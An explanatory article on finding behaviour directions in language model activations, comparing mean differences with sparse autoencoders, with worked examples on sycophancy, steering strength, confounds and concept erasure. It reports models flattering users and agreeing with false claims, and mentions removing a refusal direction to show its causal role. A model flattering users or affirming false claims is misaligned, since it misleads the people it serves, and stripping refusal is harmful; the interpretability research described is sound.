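# Finding behaviour directions in language models: sparse autoencoders compared with mean differences

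## What a behaviour direction is and how it is used

A behaviour direction is a vector in the internal activations of a language model that tracks one behaviour, such as refusing a request, flattering the user or answering in JSON. Researchers use it in two ways. *Reading* means scoring the model's activations against the direction to detect the behaviour. *Writing*, or steering, means adding the direction to the activations, or removing it from them, while the model runs, to make the behaviour more or less common. Neither use changes the model's weights.

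Researchers find most behaviour directions with one of two kinds of method. One takes the average activation on texts with the behaviour and subtracts the average on texts without it. The other trains a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split activations into many recurring components, then picks the component that best matches the behaviour.

### Activations and the residual stream

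A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In GPT-2-XL, each list has 1,600 numbers, so a 100-token reply produces 100 lists of 1,600 numbers at every layer.

The activations that matter here sit in the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads from and adds to:

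new h = old h + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part works on each token separately. Steering depends on the fact that layers only add to a running sum, so a vector inserted partway through the model stays in the sum unless later layers add something that cancels it.

A list of 1,600 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. A direction in that space can represent a behaviour if activations lie further along it when the behaviour is present. To find a direction for flattery, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, wrote arithmetic and factual questions in which a user proposes an answer, and paired them with replies that did or did not open with fawning praise. They varied the wording of the praise so that the direction would not just track one adjective, and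 included decoys such as "perfectly adequate", which is phrased like a compliment but isn't one. To get the direction, they averaged the activations at the end of the praising replies and subtracted the corresponding average for the plain replies.

The direction for praising the user turned out to be nearly at right angles to the direction for agreeing with a user's false claim. A model that says "You are brilliant" and then confirms that 18 − 12 = 5 is showing two behaviours that are represented separately in its activations. A direction labelled "sycophancy" may therefore mix the two, depending on the texts used to find it.

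### Reading

To read, multiply the activation h and the direction v entry by entry and add up the products. This is the dot product:

s = h·v

In a toy model with two numbers per token, let the direction be v = (0.6, 0.8) and a token's activation be h = (3, 1). The score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Because v has length 1, the score is how far the activation extends along it. A detector needs a threshold and flags everything that scores above it. It also needs a rule for combining token scores into one score per text, such as taking the highest or the average. Vennemeyer and colleagues needed no such rule because they scored only one token, at the end of the reply.

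Raising the detection threshold tends to reduce false alarms but miss more cases. Suppose two flattering replies score 4.1 and 2.0, and three plain replies score 2.6, 0.9 and −0.3. A threshold of 1.5 catches both flattering replies but wrongly flags one plain reply. A threshold of 3 raises no false alarms but misses one flattering reply. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots this trade-off across all thresholds, equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The reply at 4.1 scores above all three plain replies and the reply at 2.0 scores above two, so the flattering reply scores higher in 5 of the 6 possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The directions that Vennemeyer and colleagues found had AUROCs above 0.9.

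AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the replies. Doubling the length of v doubles every score but doesn't change the AUROC. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare the behaviour is, so when only one reply in a thousand is flattering, most of the replies flagged by a detector with a high AUROC can still be false alarms.

### Writing

The common way to steer is to add a multiple of the direction to the activation at some layer and let the remaining layers run as usual:

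h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes away from it. In the toy model, α = 5 turns (3, 1) into (6, 5), and the score rises from 2.6 to 7.6. That rise of exactly 5 follows from the arithmetic, so it isn't evidence that the model flatters more. Any change in flattery depends on what the later layers do with the altered activation, and can only be checked in the model's output.

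*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user proposes eating nothing but dessert. With a sycophancy vector added at strength 2, Llama 2 replies that this is a great idea; at strength −2, it declines to recommend the diet. Steering along the flattery direction also changes behaviour, and does so fairly selectively. In Qwen3-30B, it changed the rate of praise about 22 times as much, averaged over the layers, as it changed the kind of agreement it affected most. That test used tidy, synthetic questions, though. When Vennemeyer and colleagues steered along the direction for false agreement on harder questions, sycophancy shifted by only 3 to 4.5 percentage points, even at strengths of 32 and −32.

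Removal is the other option. It subtracts the part of h that lies along v. For a v of length 1:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

In the toy model, removal gives (1.44, −1.08), which has a score of zero. Removal subtracts only the component each token already has along the direction, and it has no strength to tune. Adding a negative multiple of the direction instead shifts every token by the same amount and can push the score well below zero. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that Arditi and colleagues used removal to confirm that a refusal direction plays a causal part in refusing.

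### What happens as the strength grows

α must be large enough to change the text visibly, but not so large that it ruins it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out how α affects the text between these extremes in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, using proofs for a simplified model and experiments on eleven real models.

As the steering strength α increases, the probability of the target concept in the output rises along an S-curve. Most individual words become more likely, peak, and then become less likely, and words unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones. There is therefore a range of strengths in which the concept is prominent and the vocabulary has not yet narrowed to a few words.

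Pushing the model along the direction also makes it worse at predicting ordinary text. For small pushes, the increase in prediction error is roughly proportional to α², where α is the strength of the push. Doubling a small α therefore roughly quadruples the increase, and a light push does little harm. The simplified model has learned its training data perfectly, so a small push in either direction can only increase the error, and the first-order effect is zero. Prediction error plotted against α was U-shaped in all eleven models.

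At very large α the damage levels off because transformers rescale their activations before using them. Once αv is much larger than h, the rescaled sum is almost entirely v, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. With a sycophancy vector at α = 200, the most likely next words included "you", "superior", "brilliant" and "impeccable", whatever the user had asked.

The curve is not always S-shaped. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering and detection methods, that in earlier layers the presence of the concept rose with steering strength and then fell. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also saw occasional exceptions, including some where punctuation displaced the concept's words.

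The effect of a given α depends on the length of v and on the typical size of activations in the model. Panickssery and colleagues used multipliers around 2. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which rescales every vector to length 1, used multipliers of 2,000 on one model and 200 on another. In practice, people try increasing strengths and stop when the quality of the output drops. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) kept only strengths at which at most 10% of answers became impossible to classify as sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

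### Two ways to find the vector

Computing the mean difference requires two labelled sets of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. The sets should be as alike as possible in other respects, because any other average difference between them also ends up in the vector. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that differ only in the final answer letter, and report that the computation took less than five minutes on a single graphics processor. The same vector can then be used to detect the behaviour in the model's activations (reading) and to change the behaviour (writing).

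A sparse autoencoder starts from unlabelled text. Its builders run a large corpus through the model, collect the activations, and train a small network to rebuild each one from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. The entries are its features. Every feature has two vectors of its own. The encoder vector e determines how active the feature is, and the decoder vector d is what the feature contributes to the rebuilt activation:

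activity f = max(0, e·h + bias)

rebuilt h = constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The encoder vector is used to detect a feature and the decoder vector is used to add it to the activations, and the two can point in different directions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from the AI company Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. Training at that scale is expensive, but anyone can download trained dictionaries for some open models, such as Google's Gemma 2.

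The features have no names, so the researcher has to find the one for flattery. Usually another language model writes a short description of each feature from the texts that activate it, and the researcher searches the descriptions. The researcher can also score every feature on labelled examples and keep the one that best detects flattery, as Wu and colleagues did in one variant. That works, but it requires the contrast data that the sparse autoencoder was supposed to make unnecessary.

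### The assumption behind both

Both families rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents meaningful concepts as directions in its activation space. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) takes two more specific claims from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. The first is that intensity is scaling, meaning that the stronger the concept, the further the activation extends along its direction. The second is that composition is addition, meaning that a model represents several concepts together by summing their vectors. Reading by dot product relies on the first claim. Writing relies on both, because it assumes that adding v adds flattery, that adding more v adds more flattery, and that the rest of the activation keeps its meaning.

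Sparse autoencoders also rely on superposition, the assumption that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Without this assumption, a dictionary of millions of features for an activation of a few thousand numbers would make little sense.

A single behaviour direction can work without the full hypothesis being true, as long as the behaviour is close to linear in the given model and layer. That condition can fail. Hewitt built steering vectors that violate both of Olah's claims, and *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* reports no usable direction for giving in when a user pushes back.

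### Form and estimator

Any steering method involves two choices that are easy to confuse. The *form* of the intervention is what happens to the activation, such as adding a fixed vector or removing a component. The *estimator* is the procedure used to compute the vector. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, write several well-known methods in the same form, adding a vector v to the activation h, and show that they differ in how they compute v. Some use a mean of differences, some use the main axis of variation in the data, and others use the weights of a trained classifier. *Playing Devil's Advocate* likewise uses the same equation for vectors from labelled sycophantic answers and vectors from role-play personas.

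How a direction is applied affects the result. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* finds that methods of applying a direction differ mainly in how they combine turning an activation towards it with changing the activation's length. The original work on Claude 3 Sonnet clamped features, which means it forced a feature's activity to a chosen value, whereas work with mean differences mostly adds a fixed vector. Comparing those results directly would confuse the effect of where the vector came from with the effect of how it was applied. A fair comparison of mean differences with sparse autoencoders adds the vector in both cases, at the same layer, and tunes α separately for each.

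### History

Before today's language models, researchers had already done arithmetic on internal vectors, using it on word vectors and to add smiles to generated faces. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) applied it to text generation with a single pair of prompts, subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". A similar vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL mention weddings in over 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used differences between class averages to find a direction for true and false statements. In December 2023, Panickssery and colleagues (often cited as Rimsky and colleagues) used hundreds of pairs instead of one to reduce noise, and named the method contrastive activation addition.

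Researchers at Anthropic were developing the sparse autoencoder approach during the same months. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, but it was an open question whether the method would work on a full-sized model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet and found features that included some for sycophancy.

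## Extracting a direction by mean difference

Computing a mean difference takes a few lines of code. Most of the work comes earlier, in choosing which texts to contrast, who writes them, which tokens to average over and which layer to take the activations from, and these choices can matter more than the formula.

### Writing the contrast data

The answer-letter questions of Panickssery and colleagues come close to the ideal of two sets that differ only in the behaviour. In one question, the user proposes changing the model so that it uses more slang, and the model can (A) agree or (B) refuse. The positive text is the question followed by A, and the negative text is the same question followed by B, so everything before the letter cancels in the subtraction. The letters cancel only if A is the positive answer about as often as B. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be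 used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, balanced the letters by assigning them at random for each pair.

Choosing an answer letter is a narrow test of a behaviour, although Panickssery and colleagues found that their vectors also shifted free-form answers. Contrasting whole replies is closer to how people use a model, but they are harder to match because a flattering reply may also be longer, warmer and less precise than a plain one.

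Using more contrast examples helps, even if the examples are less striking. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) varied the number of examples and found that vectors from larger sets gave better results and could be used at higher steering strengths, although the raw gap between the two averages shrank. The gap can shrink while the vector improves because noise in a small sample makes the difference longer without making it more accurate.

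A few mislabelled examples also do little damage if the errors are random. If a fraction ε of each set belongs in the other, the difference becomes (1 − 2ε) times the correct one, so 10% of wrong labels shortens the vector by a fifth without changing its direction. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) tested several kinds of corruption on sets of 1,000 pairs. Random corruption tended to have no significant effect, while systematic corruption clearly weakened steering for most behaviours. Using a robust average, which is less sensitive to outliers, instead of the ordinary one repaired most of the damage until the corrupted share reached 40%.

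### Whose text, and which tokens

The activations can come from three kinds of text:

- Fixed prompts that call for the behaviour, with no reply. These are cheap and easy to match, but the vector may capture the instruction instead of the behaviour.
- Replies that a person or another model has written. These give full control over the wording and can show behaviours that the target model rarely produces. The target model only processes the text, though, and processing flattery may differ from being about to produce it.
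- The target model's own replies. These produce the kind of activations that steering will later alter, but someone has to generate the replies and check that they show the behaviour.

The choice of tokens depends partly on the text. With a fixed prompt, researchers usually take the activation at the last token, where the model is about to start its reply. When the text includes a reply, they often average the activations over all of the reply's tokens, which reduces noise but dilutes a behaviour that shows in only a few words.

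In July 2026, Ye, Ran and colleagues tested these choices in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. They used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 20 targets: 11 everyday topics such as cats or coffee, 7 styles such as angry or emoji-heavy, refusal, and nonsense answers. For each target they computed vectors from 16 source prompts, varying only which text the prompts contained and which tokens supplied the activations. They always steered by adding the vector. A reply counted as a success if another language model judged that it showed the target and was still readable. The scores below are success rates averaged over the models, the four groups of targets and up to five ways of computing the vector.

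| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Averaging over the answer alone worked worst, although the behaviour is plainest in that text. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the useful activations come from the moment when the model is about to produce the behaviour, while activations from text that already contains it mostly reflect what has happened. They tested this on tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, where the work is finished once the answer appears. Activations from just before the answer steered the model far better than averages that included the answer. In an emoji-heavy reply, however, the model is always about to produce the next emoji, which would explain why averaging over prompt and answer did fairly well.

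The ranking of the top two conditions is less certain than their lead over the answer-only conditions. For mean differences on Gemma 2 9B, averaging over the prompt and answer scored 0.786, using the last token of the prompt scored 0.767, and averaging over the answer alone scored 0.324. Refusal was an exception, with its best score, 0.625, coming from the last token of the answer alone. Ye and colleagues reported the best result over a grid of layers and strengths, which inflates every score. When they chose those settings on separate questions, the last token of the prompt still beat the answer-only average by 20 to 29 percentage points. The study did not compare written answers with the model's own replies.

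A success rate also doesn't show whether a vector carries the intended behaviour or something correlated with it. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built vectors for risk-taking in nine ways and tested them on two gambling tasks and two questionnaires, with random vectors as the baseline. Vectors from descriptions of risk-loving people changed what the models reported about themselves, but beat the baseline in none of 40 behavioural tests. Vectors from the models' own bolder and more cautious choices beat it in all 16 of their tests, but only 7% of their effect carried over to the other gambling task. Vectors from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" changed both self-report and behaviour, but only 32% of the behavioural effect remained after Kocielnik and colleagues removed surface cues from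 these vectors, chiefly a leaning towards large quantities. The prompts in the study by Ye and colleagues contain instructions of this kind, so the high scores in that study need the same check.

### Choosing the layer

Researchers usually choose a layer by computing a vector at every layer, steering with each one on held-out questions, and keeping the best. Panickssery and colleagues found the strongest effects around layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and at layer 14 or 15 of the 13-billion-parameter version. Their plots suggest that very early layers fail because activations there cluster only by answer letter. About a third of the way through the model, activations begin to separate by behaviour as well. For refusal, this happened abruptly between layers 9 and 10.

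Im and Li saw the same rise towards the middle layers, followed by a decline. They also compared activations from four places within a layer, and the residual stream tended to work best. A full sweep is not always necessary. *Persona Matters* (2026) fixed one layer per model for every trait, which saves effort and removes one way to overfit.

### Subtracting

With N matched pairs, where h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ are the activations for the positive and negative text of pair i, the paired formula averages the differences:

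v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

The unpaired formula, which *Selective Steering* (2026) uses, subtracts one centroid from the other. A centroid is the average activation of one class of texts:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

On matched sets, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as subtracting one set's centroid (its mean activation) from the other's, because the sum of the differences equals the difference of the sums. For example, suppose two flattering replies have activations (4, 2) and (2, 4), and the plain replies to the same questions have (1, 1) and (1, 3). The differences are (3, 1) and (1, 1), which average to (2, 1). The centroids are (3, 3) and (1, 2), and subtracting the second from the first also gives (2, 1).

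Averaging the differences within pairs therefore gives the same direction as subtracting the two means. Pairing is still useful because every question appears once on each side, so the direction can't reflect a difference in questions between the two sets. It also preserves the individual differences. If these point in very different directions, their average summarises them poorly, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links to unreliable steering. Subtracting the means also works when the sets have different sizes or when no natural pairs exist.

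### Normalising

The length of the raw mean difference is meaningful because adding the vector at strength 1 moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one. Many researchers still divide the vector by its length so that they can compare directions regardless of length. They then have to scale the strength to the size of the activations.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measure strength as a fraction of the activation's own length:

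h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. At α = 0.2, steering adds a vector of length 10 to a token's activation of length 50. Kocielnik and colleagues instead use the standard deviation of the activations along the direction as the unit, so a strength of 1 matches the typical natural variation along it. Either choice makes it easier to reuse strengths across models.

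### Subtracting a general average

Some behaviours have no obvious opposite. It is easy to collect fantasy stories, for example, but hard to say what an anti-fantasy story would be. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, proposed subtracting the average over general text, ideally a sample of the model's training data:

v = μ(target texts) − μ(general text)

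The subtraction is necessary because activations share a large offset from zero, regardless of the text. The average over fantasy stories is therefore roughly this offset plus whatever is special about fantasy. Jorgensen and colleagues showed the offset's effect by listing the words that each vector promotes most in GPT-2 XL. Without centring, the vectors for science fiction and sports both promoted "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With centring, the science fiction vector promoted "humankind" and "interstellar", and the sports vector promoted "victorious" and "triumph". Mayne and colleagues point out that the offset cancels in an ordinary mean difference.

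Centring also improved vectors that make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15 of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy averaged over six tasks was 45.7% with centring and 29.2% without, though centring did not help at every layer.

Mean-centring is close to an ordinary mean difference with loosely matched negatives. If a share p of the general text shows the behaviour, and the general text is otherwise like the texts in the two contrast sets, mean-centring gives (1 − p) times the ordinary mean difference, which is a slightly shorter vector in the same direction. In practice, the texts are rarely so alike. For example, fantasy stories differ from general text partly because they are stories, so a fantasy vector found by mean-centring also partly represents narrative.

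With several classes, such as six emotions, each class can serve as a contrast for the others. Xenos and colleagues average the class centroids to get a grand mean, then subtract it from each centroid:

μ_G = (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_C) / C

δ_c = μ_c − μ_G

The grand mean averages the class centroids rather than all the texts, so a large class doesn't dominate it. With two classes, δ is half the ordinary mean difference. With more, δ points from the average of the other classes towards class c, so anything that all the classes share cancels out. Grand-mean vectors steered better than ordinary mean differences on AXBENCH concepts in all three models that Xenos and colleagues tested.

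### Principal components and probes

Other methods can extract a direction from the same contrast data. Principal component analysis (PCA), applied to the paired differences, finds the line along which those differences vary most. The researcher then has to decide which end of the line is positive, for instance by checking which end points the same way as the mean difference. A linear probe is a classifier that learns weights w and a bias so that the score w·h + bias separates the two sets. A logistic probe turns that score into a probability, and its weights serve as the direction.

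In February 2025, Im and Li argued for preferring the mean when steering. Suppose adding a vector v* to each negative activation gave exactly its positive partner. Every difference would then equal v*, and so would their average. PCA could not find a direction, because identical differences have no variation. A probe would find roughly the right direction, but its weights would not have the right length.

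Real pairs are messier, so Im and Li ask which single vector brings the negative activations closest to their positive partners, in the sense of minimising

the average of ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖²

The mean difference is the vector with the smallest mean squared distance to the differences within the pairs, for the same reason that the average of a list of numbers is the value closest to them in this sense. This holds for any set of pairs with finite averages.

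In tests on Llama 2, the mean difference performed best on multiple-choice questions for all seven behaviours. For corrigibility, it raised the average probability of the target answer to 86%, compared with 79% for the probe and 64% for PCA of the differences. In free-form answers, the mean difference performed best on four behaviours and the probe on three.

However, the theorem measures success by the distance between activations, and the model may respond strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all to changes in others. The theorem also covers only negative examples. On questions where Llama 2 already favoured the corrigible answer, adding the mean difference cut the probability of that answer by 44 percentage points, while adding the probe's direction raised it by 11. PCA also sometimes does better than the mean difference. In the study by Ye and colleagues, PCA of the differences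 on Gemma scored 0.827 with the last token of the prompt, compared with 0.767 for the mean difference. The answer-letter format may explain part of the disagreement. If the positive answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, the differences within pairs vary most by letter, so PCA picks up the letter, while averaging cancels it out.

The mean difference is a sensible default because it has no settings to tune and a clear meaning. A probe is often better for detecting a behaviour, but a direction that detects it accurately may not steer the model effectively.

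### An automated version: persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, July 2025) automates the whole procedure for character traits such as sycophancy. Several later papers reuse the following steps with small changes.

1. The researcher names a trait and describes it in a sentence. A strong language model then writes five pairs of opposing instructions, such as one to flatter the user and one to be candid, and a rubric for scoring replies. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the description as well.
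2. The pipeline needs questions that give the trait a chance to show. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used 20 questions to extract each vector and a different 20 to evaluate it.
3. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. *Neural Transparency* (2025) collected 400 replies in this way from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.
4. Another language model scores each reply for the trait from 0 to 100. *Neural Transparency* kept replies that scored above 50 under the positive instructions and below 50 under the negative ones. *Persona Matters* also dropped incoherent replies.
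5. The pipeline averages the activations over the tokens of the remaining replies and subtracts the negative average from the positive one.

Automation makes it possible to run the procedure on many traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ran it on 240, with 2,400 replies on each side of each trait.

The scoring step removes replies that don't follow the instructions. Without it, a candid reply to an instruction to flatter would count as flattery. But the step can fail for the traits that a model most resists. The version in *Anatomy of Post-Training* discards refusals, and it goes back to the unfiltered replies if fewer than five remain on either side, which happened only for the trait "evil". Filtering can also remove a question's plain reply but keep its flattering one, so the two sets can end up with different mixtures of questions. And because the judge scores only the trait, the replies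 in the two sets may also differ in length or tone.

### When the sets differ in something else

Unequal length is enough to spoil a direction. Suppose that flattery adds a vector b to the average activation and that a long reply adds a vector ℓ. If 80% of the flattering replies are long but only 20% of the others are, the centroids are

μ⁺ = base + b + 0.8ℓ

μ⁻ = base + 0.2ℓ

and the mean difference is v = b + 0.6ℓ.

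Let b have length 1 and ℓ have length 2, at right angles to each other. The unwanted part, 0.6ℓ, then has length 1.2, so it is longer than b, the part that represents flattery. Their sum, v = b + 0.6ℓ, has length √(1² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.56. The cosine between v and b, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, is 1/1.56 ≈ 0.64. The cosine between v and ℓ is 0.77, so the extracted "flattery direction" is closer to the direction for long replies than to the one for flattery.

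The error is hard to see in the original data. The base shifts every score equally, so it can be left out. A long flattering reply then scores 3.4 against v, a long plain reply 2.4, a short flattering reply 1 and a short plain reply 0. When a flattering reply is compared with a plain one, the order is wrong only if the flattering reply is short and the plain one is long. Such pairs make up 4% of the total (0.2 × 0.2), so the AUROC is 0.96. On new data where half the replies in each class are long, the same direction has an AUROC of 0.75. The error also affects steering, since the vector makes replies longer as well as more flattering.

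Collecting more replies with the same imbalance doesn't help, because 0.6ℓ is a real difference between the two sets and not sampling noise. Balancing does. If half the replies in each set are long, the difference is

(b + 0.5ℓ) − 0.5ℓ = b

With 100 replies on each side, one could keep 20 long and 20 short replies from each. Alternatively, one could use all the replies by computing the mean difference separately for long and short ones, then averaging the two. In the example, both differences equal b.

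Xenos and colleagues ran a similar experiment on real activations. They built vectors for ten concepts, first from texts with a natural mix of topics and then from sets of the same size in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. With the skewed sets, the steering score of the grand-mean vectors fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and their cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.85. Subtracting the part of each vector along the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583.

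That repair requires knowing the confound. Xenos and colleagues also tried a filter that works without this knowledge. It keeps only the part of the vector lying in directions where the target texts vary more than the texts of other classes, and it scored 0.543 on the skewed data. The filter also improved mean differences from data with no planted confound, which suggests that ordinary contrast data contains many confounds too.

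Some confounds come from how researchers choose the two sets. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models (2026)* looks at vectors made by subtracting a model's mean activation on its failures from its mean activation on its successes. The task has two possible labels, such as whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If most failures fall under one label, the vector mainly captures a preference for the other label. The suggested remedy is again to balance the sets, this time by giving the successes and failures the same mix of labels, but balancing can only remove differences that researchers have thought to measure.

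### What removing the mean difference guarantees

Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that neutralising the mean difference is necessary and sufficient to erase all linearly available information about a two-class concept from a set of activations.

The centroids differ by v, so removing everything along v makes them coincide. Every linear score then has the same average in both classes. Under the usual training losses, a linear classifier on such data can do no better than giving every text the same score. If some of the difference between the centroids remains, it can do better.

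A 2023 post by Belrose for the research group EleutherAI extends the argument to adding the direction. The labels in contrast data may be noisy, or the model's concept may only roughly match the researcher's. Suppose the model's concept corresponds to an unknown linear score, and this score predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess. Its weights must then have a positive dot product with the mean difference, so adding the mean difference always raises the score. Adding any other direction would lower some score that meets the same condition. The mean difference is therefore the safest choice in the worst case, though another direction may work better in a particular model.

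Removal makes the averages of the two classes equal, but it doesn't erase every difference between them. Suppose that, after removal, four flattering replies score 1, 1, 1 and −3 along some other direction, while all the plain replies score 0. Both averages are zero, as the theorem requires. Yet classifying every nonzero score as flattery separates the classes perfectly, and a nonlinear network could learn that rule. Even ranking the replies by score works fairly well, because three of the four flattering replies score above every plain one, giving an AUROC of 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC. The model's later layers are also nonlinear, so it can still flatter after the removal.

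One variant of LEACE uses the true label of each text to shift the activations of the two classes onto the same average. EleutherAI warns that this shift can leave traces of the label. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained on the altered activations were often better at recovering the concept than networks trained on the originals. Standard LEACE doesn't use the labels of the texts it alters, so it cannot add information in this way.

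Removing a direction can also change the activations more than necessary. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that subtracting the component along v is the smallest sufficient change only when the activations have an average of zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. LEACE corrects for the actual variances and correlations.

Finally, the theorem applies only to the labelled data, including its confounds. In the example with long replies, removing v = b + 0.6ℓ makes the two original centroids coincide. But on replies balanced for length, the centroids still differ by 77% of the norm of b, so a linear probe could still detect flattery.

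## Extracting a direction from a sparse autoencoder

A mean difference combines everything that differs between two sets of texts into one vector. This is why the direction in the example with long replies included both length and flattery. A sparse autoencoder splits the model's activations into features before the researcher chooses a direction, so if flattery and length have separate features, the researcher can use the flattery feature alone.

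### From activation to features and back

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation h in four steps:

1. Each feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ and a bias bᵢ, which give it a score: zᵢ = eᵢ·h + bᵢ
2. A function σ replaces low scores with zero: fᵢ = σ(zᵢ)
3. The resulting activities form the sparse code, a long list in which nearly every entry is zero.
4. The decoder multiplies each activity by that feature's decoder vector dᵢ and adds everything to a constant c: ĥ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

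The dictionary has many more features than the activation has numbers. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a collection of dictionaries for the Qwen family of open models. For the model with 8 billion parameters, each activation has 4,096 numbers and each dictionary has about 65,000 features, of which at most 50 or 100 are active on any one token.

### Training

Training adjusts the vectors, the biases and the constant to minimise a loss, averaged over activations from a large corpus:

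loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(f) measures how much of the dictionary the code uses, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalises that use. Raising λ reduces the number of active features per token, which makes the code easier to interpret but the reconstruction less accurate. The loss doesn't refer to behaviour, so the autoencoder learns a feature for flattery only if that feature helps to reconstruct activations from few active features.

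The main designs differ in σ and in how they enforce sparsity. For four features with the scores in the top row, they give these activities:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder score | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −2.0 |
| ReLU | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| TopK with K = 1 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU keeps every positive score. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues used it with an L1 penalty, in which S(f) is the sum of the activities. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with this design. The first is that a feature that should be inactive often has a slightly positive score, like the 0.3 in the table, and ReLU keeps it. Lowering the bias would remove it, but would also lower the feature's activity where the feature should be active. The second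 is that the L1 penalty increases with the strength of the active features as well as their number. Suppose a feature would ideally have an activity of 4, its decoder vector has length 1, and λ is 1. Training then minimises (4 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 3.5, so the code understates the feature's activity.

TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Every token gets the same number of active features, however simple or complicated its activation is. Whether a flattery feature is active also depends on the other features' scores, so a score of 1.5 may be among the K largest on one token but not on another.

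JumpReLU gives every feature its own threshold and leaves scores above it unchanged. Its L0 penalty counts the active features, regardless of their strength. In the simple case above, a feature with an ideal activity of m removes m² of squared error and adds a penalty of λ, so using it lowers the loss when m is greater than √λ, and shrinking its activity brings no gain. The thresholds are hard to train because moving one slightly usually changes nothing for any one token, so ordinary gradient methods get no signal. The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its slope from the tokens whose scores are close to the threshold.

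"Jumping Ahead" compared sparse autoencoder designs on Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 features. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK, and the features of both were similarly interpretable in human ratings and automated tests. Both designs also produced a few features active on more than 10% of tokens. These made up less than 0.06% of a JumpReLU dictionary and tended to be harder to interpret.

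### Every feature has two vectors

A mean difference uses the same vector to measure a behaviour and to steer it. A sparse autoencoder feature uses its encoder vector e to measure and a multiple of its decoder vector, αd, to steer. The two vectors differ because the decoder vectors of different features overlap. Suppose flattery has the decoder vector d₁ = (1, 0) and enthusiasm has d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). An enthusiastic reply with no flattery might have the activation 3d₂ = (1.8, 2.4). Its dot product with d₁ is 1.8, which wrongly indicates flattery. Its dot product with the encoder vector e₁ = (1, −0.75) is 1.8 − 1.8 = 0, because e₁ is at right angles to d₂. The dot product of e₁ with d₁ is 1, so e₁ still measures flattery correctly.

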